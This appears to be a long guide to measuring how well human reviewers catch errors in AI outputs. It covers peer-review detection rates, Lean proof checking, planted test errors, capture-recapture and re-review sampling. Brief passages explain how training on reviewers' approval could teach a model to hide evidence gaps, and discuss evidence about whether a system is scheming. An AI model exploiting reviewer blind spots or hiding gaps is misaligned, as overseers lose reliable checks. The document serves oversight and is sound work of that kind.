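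Outputs from the same model also tend to share mistakes, since the same training produced them all. This can make a mistake easier to detect when many reviewers divide the checking. If 100 reports contain the same hard error, and a different reviewer reads each one with a 7.4% chance of noticing it, at least one reviewer will almost certainly notice it. The organisation benefits from this repetition only if it then searches the other reports for the same error. If it corrects only the reports in which reviewers flagged the error, about 93 of the 100 go out uncorrected. Repetition doesn't help if the error is one that this kind of reviewer never notices, like the impossible patient that 260 readers overlooked.

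Bowkis and colleagues give two further reasons, volume and incomprehensibility. Volume pressures reviewers to hurry. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in one day. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript, checking them all would take about 15 working years.

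Bowkis and colleagues expect that work on keeping very advanced AI safe may rely on concepts people cannot follow. Nobody has shown this yet. The nearest thing to evidence is that results now appear before anyone understands them, but people may still come to understand those results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, a computer scientist's response to the October release, discusses what could follow "if and when" mathematicians understand the new ideas.

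Peer review studies provide very little evidence about what happens when work is beyond every available reviewer, because journals pick reviewers who know the field. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list five weak points in human supervision of AI, including limited attention, biased judgement and checking that is limited by the checker's expertise. The journal trials provide a good deal of evidence about the first two.

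### What reviewers of AI output can do that journals can't

Other differences favour the organisation. It employs its reviewers, so it can give them time, plant errors to measure what they catch, and replace those who don't read the output. It can keep complete logs, which greatly improved detection in the study of AI scientist systems. It can also run the same task twice. If the runs give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, and a reviewer knows where to look. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, since a model may make the same mistake twice.

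A reviewer can also question an AI system for as long as necessary, whereas an author might take weeks to reply. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when questioning justifies accepting a claim. In their procedure, the reviewer asks for small details and checks each one, rejecting the claim if any check fails and accepting it once enough have passed.

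One of their examples is matrix multiplication. An AI system claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third, C. Instead of repeating the whole calculation, the reviewer picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × *r*) with C × *r*. A wrong C passes this check at most half the time, however clever the system is. So after *k* checks, if the reviewer does each one correctly:

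chance of accepting a wrong answer ≤ (1/2)ᵏ

Five checks bring this down to about 3%. But each check is another chance to reject a right answer by mistake. A reviewer who carries out each check correctly 97% of the time might accept as few as 86% of right answers after five checks (0.97⁵) and 54% after 20.

The guarantee depends on each check having a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the system replies. Asking a model whether its analysis is sound has no known chance of doing so, and most reports contain nothing as easy to check as matrix multiplication. Zhang and colleagues tested one AI model questioning another, with no human participants. Answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

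Open-ended questioning can backfire. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) in which a person questioned an adviser who might be arguing for a wrong answer. Many of the person's errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

### What is left to check in a verified proof

The largest advantage is that a computer can check some kinds of work completely. The 722 manuscripts show the extent of this advantage. They presented full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that another 14 had needed repairs by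 10 October, and calls this normal for advanced mathematics. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts. The true share with errors may be higher, since nobody could have read all 722 carefully in four days.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had any Lean code. The detection rates from peer review don't apply to the steps that Lean has checked, because the computer examines all of them and fatigue doesn't affect it.

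People still have to check that the computer proved the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns whole numbers greater than zero, but an obvious way of writing it in Lean fails to exclude zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it would pass. A mistake that makes the statement weaker than the theorem is more dangerous, because the computer will accept a proof of the weaker statement.

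Of the 290 results in the OpenAI release that have Lean code, about 38, or about one in eight, have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. Someone who took "checked in Lean" to cover the main theorem would be wrong about those papers, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from section 5.

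For an expert, comparing the statements is usually easy, but it can take a long time when a statement relies on many new definitions. Xena describes a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, in which about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means. Reading them would take 28 hours at the careful pace of 200 lines an hour that Kemerer and Paulk found for code, and mathematical definitions probably take longer to read. That is still far less time than reading a whole proof can take. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which would take 65,000 hours at the same pace.

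The checking program can have faults too. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents have become very good at finding these faults. Lean now comes with four extra checkers, and users can run a proof through all of them. Two of the checkers use the same method in different programming languages, so a fault in one language's software is unlikely to affect both. The same reasoning supports choosing human reviewers with different weaknesses. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends the strictest checks for AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, and groups such proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead.

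A proof checker also cannot check whether a result is new, important or properly credited. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that after an earlier OpenAI release in August 2026, experts complained that some of the work drew on other mathematicians' ideas without adequate citation. Finding an omission like this takes someone who knows the literature.

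Machine checking of a formal proof replaces a long, error-prone reading with a shorter one. But most reports an organisation needs to check, such as forecasts or judgements that a system is safe to release, cannot be turned into formal proofs.

### Judging one output and training a model

A review can decide what happens to one AI output, as a journal's reviews do for a paper. It can also serve as a training signal, which changes how a model behaves in future. The same reviewer mistake has different effects in the two cases.

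Take a model that can answer a question in two ways. A cautious answer deserves 6 out of 10, and a confident but less accurate one deserves 5. Each reviewer's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and every reviewer may also add 1.5 points for confidence. As with averaged scores, only the random errors cancel out over many comparisons:

| Reviewers' errors | Better answer wins one comparison | Better answer wins on average over 1,000 |
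|---|---|---|
| Random only | 64% | Almost certain |
| Random, plus 1.5 points for confidence | 43% | Almost impossible |

Random errors do more damage when a review decides whether one output is released than when reviews are used to train a model. An organisation that releases a bad report gets no benefit from having judged 999 others correctly. In training, random errors mostly slow the learning because they cancel out over many reviews, except for rare kinds of output that have too few reviews. Consistent errors do damage in both cases, and in training the model learns to produce more of whatever reviewers overrate.

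A detection rate of 29% could be good enough for training, because training favors whichever version of a report gets fewer flags. If reviewers flag 29% of reports with a certain error and 10% of sound ones, training would still steer the model away from the error. But if they flag 10% of reports that state a gap in the evidence and only 7% of those that hide it, training on their flags would teach the model to hide the gap, even though each reviewer is trying to catch hidden gaps.

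It also means that reviewers are poor final judges of a model trained on their own opinions. The remaining errors are mostly ones they miss, so a final check should use different people or methods.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train models on work that people judge badly. One is to train on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, but developers who can't judge the harder work can't measure whether it does. The other is to divide a hard judgement into easier ones, which helps only if people judge the pieces better than the whole and somebody can combine the answers correctly.

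### Many sound papers, one shared assumption

Combining the answers is difficult even if reviewers make no mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten sound papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave.

Say that scheming and not scheming seem equally likely at first, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers were independent, the odds against scheming would double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, which leaves a chance of about 0.1%. Now suppose that, after all ten results, there is still a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are uninformative and the chance of scheming is still 50%:

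chance of scheming = 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 10%

The risk is about 100 times what it seemed, and another 90 papers of the same kind would leave it at 10%. Only evidence about the theory itself, or evidence that doesn't depend on the theory, would lower the risk.

Reviewers who each read one paper are unlikely to notice an error that affects several papers, so someone has to compare the papers' assumptions. This was easy with OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts because two of them openly used a construction that the error had invalidated. But an assumption that everyone in a field takes for granted may not appear in any of the papers.

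Having an AI agent choose a few key papers would leave less to combine, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust the agent's choice. In most sciences, later results eventually expose a shared mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers can't count on this, because the result that exposes the mistake may be the harm their work was supposed to prevent.

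Peer review research has no figure for this kind of failure, since reviewers judge papers one at a time.

### Which way to adjust the figures

The similarity between checking papers and checking AI output depends on the task. The 25–34% from the medical journals is a reasonable starting point for a report that resembles a paper, reviewed by people who know its subject. For other tasks, an organisation should adjust it or stop using it:

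| Task | Adjustment to the 25–34% | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of a proof in Lean | Do not use it | A computer checks every step |
| Whether a formal statement means what the paper claims | Higher if it is short; unknown if it needs thousands of lines of definitions | Experts usually find the comparison easy |
| Fixed questions about a sentence or a single feature | Higher, up to about 85% | The reviewer must answer each one |
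| A whole report in the reviewer's own field | None to begin with | One clinician found 34% of errors in AI medical answers |
| The same report with complete logs and time to use them | Higher | Evidence of discarded or altered work becomes visible |
| A correct conclusion with faulty reasoning | Slightly lower | Experts found 26% of such faults in arguments about code |
| Output from a model trained on similar reviewers' approval | Lower, by an unknown amount | The errors left are those that reviewers tend to miss |
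| Work that no available reviewer can follow | Close to zero | More reviewers do not supply the missing understanding |
| A safety judgement based on many related results | Do not use it | Each result can be sound while the combined judgement is wrong |

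## Planning a scheme and measuring what it misses

An organisation can use these figures to estimate what a checking scheme will cost and catch before it hires anyone. The estimate will be rough, so it also needs ways to measure how the scheme performs once it is running. Here is one plan, with the basis for each number:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs a week | 10,000 | Assumed |
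| Outputs with one serious error | 2% (the rest have none) | Assumed |
| Reviewers per output | 3, working independently | The organisation's choice; independence assumed |
| Time per review | 1 hour | Assumed |
| False alarm rate of each reviewer | 5% | Assumed |
| Easy errors | Half of all errors, each caught 50% of the time | Split assumed; average matches the *BMJ* trial's 29% |
| Hard errors | Half of all errors, each caught 7.4% of the time | As above |

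### The weekly budget

Reviewing 10,000 outputs a week three times each, at an hour per review, takes 30,000 hours, or 750 people working 40 hours each. If meetings and breaks leave each person 30 hours for reading, the organisation needs 1,000 people.

The outputs contain 200 errors, 100 of each kind. If the organisation acts on any flag, the formula for several reviewers gives:

easy errors caught = 100 × (1 − 0.5³) ≈ 87.5

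hard errors caught = 100 × (1 − 0.926³) ≈ 20.6

sound outputs flagged = 9,800 × (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 1,398

The scheme therefore catches about 108 of the 200 errors and raises about 1,400 false alarms. If the organisation requires two flags, the scheme catches about 52 errors, fewer than two of them hard, and raises about 71 false alarms.

With the first rule, only one flagged output in 14 has an error. But checking all 1,500 at ten minutes each takes 250 hours, less than 1% of the reading time. Requiring two flags would save about 230 of those hours and let 56 more errors through.

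### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the rule of acting on any flag.

| Change to the plan | Hours a week | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 108 | 92 | 1,398 |
| One reviewer per output | 10,000 | 57 | 143 | 490 |
| Five reviewers per output | 50,000 | 129 | 71 | 2,217 |
| 4% of outputs have an error | 30,000 | 216 | 184 | 1,369 |
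| False alarm rate of 10% | 30,000 | 108 | 92 | 2,656 |
| 90% of errors are hard | 30,000 | 55 | 145 | 1,398 |
| Reviewers catch hard errors as often as easy ones | 30,000 | 175 | 25 | 1,398 |

The difficulty of the errors matters most. With the same staff, the scheme catches from 55 to 175 errors, depending on how many are hard for reviewers to see. The 90% figure comes from the earlier example of a model trained on reviewers' approval, so an organisation could catch half as many errors after switching models, even if its reviewers work as before.

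Adding two reviewers per output takes another 20,000 hours a week and catches 21 more errors. If a fixed list of questions instead made half of the hard errors as easy to catch as the others, the three reviewers would catch about 142 errors, 34 more than before. Answering the questions might take each reviewer a few extra minutes. The false alarm rate matters much less as long as flags are quick to check, since doubling it adds about 210 hours of checking.

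### Putting the hours into riskier outputs

The same 30,000 hours would be enough for six reviewers to read each of the 5,000 outputs most likely to contain an error, if nobody read the rest. Six reviewers catch 68% of the errors in what they read, compared with 54% for three. The organisation would catch as many errors as before only if the riskier half contained at least 80% of them (0.54 / 0.68).

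A less extreme division works better. If the riskier half contains 80% of the errors, five reviewers on each of those outputs and one on each of the others catch about 115 errors. If the risk ranking is worthless, the reviewers catch 93, or 15 fewer than if every output had the same number of reviewers.

Choosing which outputs to review matters more when the budget is small. With 1,500 hours, or about 38 people, three reviewers can read each of 500 outputs, 5% of the total. A random 500 would contain about ten errors, of which the reviewers would catch five. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, measured how much a risk score can improve on random selection. They had three small open models solve maths problems and judge their own answers, then trained a classifier on the models' internal activity to predict which answers were wrong. The 5% of answers scored as riskiest contained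 between 10% and 49% of the errors. At those rates, the 500 outputs would contain 20 to 97 errors, and the reviewers would catch 11 to 53.

The 10% was about the highest result possible, because the model got 49% of its answers wrong and no 5% of those answers could have contained more than about 10% of the errors. The best result came from a model that was wrong only 6% of the time, which is closer to the plan's 2%. However, the scores ranked answers less well in all six tests on a different set of maths problems from the one used in training. Some technical settings also changed between the two sets, so the new problems may not be the only reason. An organisation should test a risk score on its own outputs, and retest it whenever the model or the task changes.

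Gulati and Wunder also give a formula for what remains in the outputs that nobody reads:

error rate in unread outputs = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors selected) / (1 − share of outputs selected)

If 2% of all outputs have errors and the 5% selected for review contain 49% of those errors, the unread outputs have an error rate of 2% × 0.51 / 0.95, or 1.1%. So in a batch of 10,000 outputs, even a very good score leaves about 100 errors that no person sees.

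A model's stated confidence can also serve as a risk score, but models differ in how well their confidence predicts their mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems that audited patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability by sending the least confident cases to people, an organisation would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. On 10,000 cases, that is a difference of 960 reviews.

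### Planting errors as a routine

The plan's detection rates come from other people's reviewers, so the organisation should measure its own reviewers' rates by planting errors in their ordinary work. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, has done something similar since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center's quality staff invent cases with known answers and submit them as if they came from police officers. The target is for these cases to make up 5% of each section's monthly casework.

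Secrecy matters because people do better when they know they are taking a test. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories had more misses and more false alarms on disguised samples than on announced ones. Errors are also easier to catch when they are frequent. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. In normal work, where cancer is rare, the radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than six radiologists did when they read all 100 cases together. A detection rate from a test with many errors will therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors in normal work.

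The organisation should instead plant errors steadily and at a low rate. One planted error for every 100 outputs would mean 100 a week in this plan and, if they are added to the normal workload, 300 more hours of reviewing each week. The estimate of the scheme's detection rate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points after one week and five after four weeks. Judging individual reviewers would take longer, because the 300 weekly readings of planted errors would be spread over 750 people. Each reviewer would take 25 weeks to meet ten planted errors, the number that earlier seemed enough to identify someone who isn't reading. At Houston's rate of 5%, it would take five weeks.

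Planted errors are a way to measure reviewers. They might also keep reviewers alert, but the evidence for this is weak. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier series of experiments tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case, so planted errors are not a substitute for a second reviewer.

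#### Which errors to plant, and how to hide them

The best source of realistic errors is the organisation's own record of mistakes that reviewers or users have found. Staff can put such a mistake back into a corrected output, or put a similar one into a new output, and change the logs and data files to match. They should include kinds of error that reviewers rarely catch, such as omissions, contradictions between distant parts, and faulty reasoning behind a correct conclusion. They should report a separate detection rate for each kind of error. A second person should confirm that every planted error is an error. To measure false alarms, the organisation also needs some outputs without planted errors that specialists have checked exhaustively.

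Reviewers notice small signs that a test case is artificial. Houston's analysts recognised 51 of the test cases, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer and others because a gun came from the laboratory's own collection. The quality staff began writing messily or with their non-dominant hand. Analysts who correctly identify a test get a gift card, and those who wrongly call a real case a test pay a dollar, so the staff learn what gave each test away.

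Airports have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Their X-ray machines project images of weapons onto pictures of real luggage to test screeners. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate a sample of these images. The screeners judged that 34% looked artificial in some specific way or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The airport's screeners detected 88% of the projected items, but some of those may have been easy to recognise as fakes. If 34% of planted errors looked fake, and reviewers caught all of those and 29% of the rest, their measured detection rate would be 53%.

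The organisation must also make sure that no planted error reaches a user. A team separate from the reviewers should keep a register that links each altered copy to its original, and the release software should block anything on the register. After the reviews, the team restores the original and corrects any natural errors the reviewers found in it. Altered copies should also stay out of training data and shared databases. Houston takes similar care with its invented cases, for example by checking DNA profiles against an internal list so that a test profile can't enter the national database. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs, which submitted 973 cases in a little over three years, needs at least two full-time staff.

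#### When reviewers catch everything

A perfect score does not mean that reviewers never miss anything. If they miss a share *p* of errors, the chance that they catch all of *n* planted ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication. Reviewers who catch all 100 planted errors could still be missing up to 3% of similar errors.

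Houston's analysts had completed 901 test cases by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily. They recognised 51 of these as tests and knew that another 40 were tests. Based on the remaining 810, the failure rate could be as high as 0.4%. In forensic biology they had completed only 16 test cases, so the failure rate there could be as high as 17%. In one case that passed, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, and the laboratory added a third check.

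The rule gives an upper limit, which is usually well above the most likely value. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic, so an organisation should not add up the limits for ten kinds of error and treat the sum as its expected miss rate.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Planted errors show how often reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. Capture-recapture instead uses the natural errors that reviewers find. Biologists developed it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then checking how many marked animals appear in a second catch.

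Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors in a set of outputs and reviewer B finds 10, and four are on both lists. A found four of B's ten, so A seems to find about 40% of errors. If A's 12 errors are 40% of the total, there are 30:

estimated total = (A's errors × B's errors) / errors on both lists = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together they found 18 different errors, so about 12 of the estimated 30 remain unseen. The estimate is sensitive to chance. With three shared errors instead of four, the estimated total would be 40, and with five it would be 24. A version of the formula for small samples, (12 + 1) × (10 + 1) / (4 + 1) − 1, gives 27.6.

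The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. In the weekly plan, each output's first and second reviewers would each find about 57 of the 200 errors, and about 26 would be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 129. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy errors, because two people seldom find the same hard one, so the formula mostly counts easy errors. It also leaves out any error that no reviewer can see. If all three reviewers together caught 108 errors, the organisation would believe it had caught 84% of the errors when it had caught 54%.

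False alarms make the estimate too high. If three of A's 12 errors and two of B's ten were false alarms, and all four shared errors were real, the correct estimate would be 9 × 8 / 4, or 18, instead of 30. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in a study of an AI-written proof. The study compared a complete index of where each piece of the proof is used with a simple text search, 82% of whose matches were correct. The capture-recapture estimate was 1.22 times the true number, as 1 / 0.82 predicts. Most flags in the weekly plan are false alarms, so the organisation must confirm them before counting them. It must also notice when two reviewers describe the same error differently, because missed matches raise the estimate too.

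The reviewers also need to have had the same job. If one checks citations and another checks calculations, they will find few or none of the same errors, and the estimate will be far too high or impossible to calculate.

#### Its record in software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate the number of defects in design documents and code since the early 1990s. The most thorough test is *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001), which used inspections of eight requirements documents by software professionals at NASA. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects, which its writers had made originally or engineers had discovered later, so the researchers could compare the estimates with the known totals.

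The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was satisfactory by the researchers' standard of a typical error within 20% and no wild results. The best method for three inspectors, called the jackknife, typically fell 27% short. It allows for errors of unequal difficulty by adding more to the total when many errors have only one finder. In its simplest form, with three reviewers:

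estimated total = errors found + 2/3 × errors found by only one reviewer

In the weekly plan, about 57 of the 108 errors would each be found by only one reviewer, so the estimate would be 108 + 38, or 146. That is better than 129 but, by coincidence, also 27% too low.

With four or more inspectors, the jackknife's typical error was small, although single estimates still varied a lot. The review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations recommend the jackknife, but that there was little experience of using it in practice. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* also found that the estimates were too low, and improved them by sorting defects into groups and using past experience to correct the result.

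An organisation with three reviewers per output should therefore treat its estimate of the remaining errors as a minimum. If the estimate is 40, there are probably more. The organisation could also have six people read a small random set of outputs, which would give a better estimate than three people reading twice as many.

Planted errors give another way to estimate the total. If reviewers catch 54% of the planted errors and 108 natural ones, there should be 108 / 0.54, or 200, natural errors. But Briand and colleagues cite software researchers who argue that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors and the same 108 natural ones, the estimate would fall to 135. Like capture-recapture, this method tends to make a scheme look better than it is.

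### Re-reviewing a random sample

The most direct way to find out what reviewers missed is to choose some released outputs at random and check them far more carefully. The people who do this should have the data, logs and sources, and several times as much time as the original reviewers had. They should not know what those reviewers concluded.

In the weekly plan, about 0.9% of released outputs still contain an error. A weekly sample of 300 would contain about three of these, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. After eight weeks, the organisation would have found about 22 errors in 2,400 outputs and could narrow the range to 0.6% to 1.4%. If each careful check takes five hours, the sample takes 1,500 hours a week, or 5% of the budget. Sampling the riskiest outputs more heavily would find more errors, but the sample must include some outputs with low risk scores,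 since the organisation would have no other way to discover that the scores are wrong.

Careful checkers also miss errors. *PaperAnchor* (2026) reports an audit of 300 numbers drawn at random from 1,192 that AI systems had added or changed in draft papers. Two AI auditors recalculated the numbers from the raw data, without the writers' notes on how to calculate them. They agreed that 13 were wrong and disagreed about nine. A person who also recalculated from the raw files passed six of the 13 wrong numbers. In three of those six, this person had accepted a written account in a results file as evidence, although another human checker had not. If re-reviewers find only half of the errors, the organisation should double the rate they report. The upper limit given by the rule of three also doubles, so if they find no errors in 300 outputs, up to 2% might have one, rather than 1%.

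Checking individual claims takes less work than checking whole outputs. Recalculating 300 of the 1,192 numbers turned up 13 errors, which suggests about 52 in total. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one. Checking a single requirement at random has a 1% chance of exposing the problem. Such spot checks can estimate how common errors are, but they will usually miss the error in any particular output. They also can't show that a necessary claim is missing.

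Users will find some errors after release, and the organisation should record each one with its type, the date and the people who reviewed the output. The total is a minimum, since many errors never cause noticeable trouble. It also makes recent work look better than older work, whose errors have had longer to appear. Comparing the errors found within 90 days of each week's release avoids this problem.

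### Signs that a scheme is failing

Some warning signs appear in ordinary records before anyone has enough planted errors or re-reviews to measure a change:

| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while outputs get longer | Reviewers are skimming | Compare detection of planted errors in the last third of outputs with the first third |
| Flags per output fall sharply after a new model arrives | Better outputs, or errors that are harder to see | Re-review a larger random sample |
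| Reviewers catch most planted errors, but re-review finds many natural ones | The planted errors are too easy or the wrong kind | Plant errors that re-review found |
| Checkers reject nearly every flag | Vague questions, or checkers in a hurry | Have someone else recheck some rejected flags |
| Several reviewers of an output use the same wording | They consulted the same AI model or one another | Ask each what they checked |
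| Users keep reporting one kind of error | No reviewer has the job of looking for it | Assign it to someone by name |

A fall in the number of flags is especially easy to misread, because both good outputs and careless reviewing can cause it. Briand and colleagues describe a proposal to set lower and upper limits on the defects inspectors find per page. Too few defects would suggest a poor inspection, and too many would suggest a poor document. They point out that inspectors might then find just enough defects to pass, so it is safer to use the limits to decide when to investigate than to set them as targets for reviewers.

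### When to slow down

An organisation should decide in advance what results would make it release less, because the teams waiting for their outputs will have reasons to explain away a bad result. Airports already do this for individual screeners. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that, under European Union rules, many airports retrain screeners whose detection rate for projected items is below a minimum, and they can't resume work until they pass a test.

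For a whole scheme, the threshold follows from the error rate that the organisation is willing to accept in released outputs:

share of errors it must catch = 1 − acceptable error rate / error rate before review

If the standard allows errors in 1% of released outputs and 2% of outputs have an error before review, reviewers must catch at least half of the errors. The plan's 54% catch rate is just enough. If the error rate before review rose to 2.2%, the scheme would no longer meet the standard.

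A result slightly above the threshold could be luck. Chatrath and colleagues propose choosing a plan on one set of cases, fixing it, and then testing it on new cases. The plan passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval meets the target. If reviewers caught 216 of 400 planted errors, or 54%, the lower limit would be 49.9%, and the plan would narrowly fail. They also recommend stating the weakest reviewer performance at which the plan would still pass, to show how much it depends on the reviewers. Because repeating a test until it succeeds proves little, an organisation that fails should change the plan and test it on new cases.

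The organisation should also set a threshold for the review backlog, say a week's work, above which it stops accepting new outputs instead of shortening the reviews.

Producing fewer outputs leaves fewer errors to catch and more reviewers for each output. If the organisation keeps its 750 reviewers but cuts production from 10,000 outputs a week to 6,000, five people can read each output instead of three. The outputs then contain 120 errors a week instead of 200, and reviewers catch 64% of them instead of 54%, so the number of errors released falls from 92 a week to 43.
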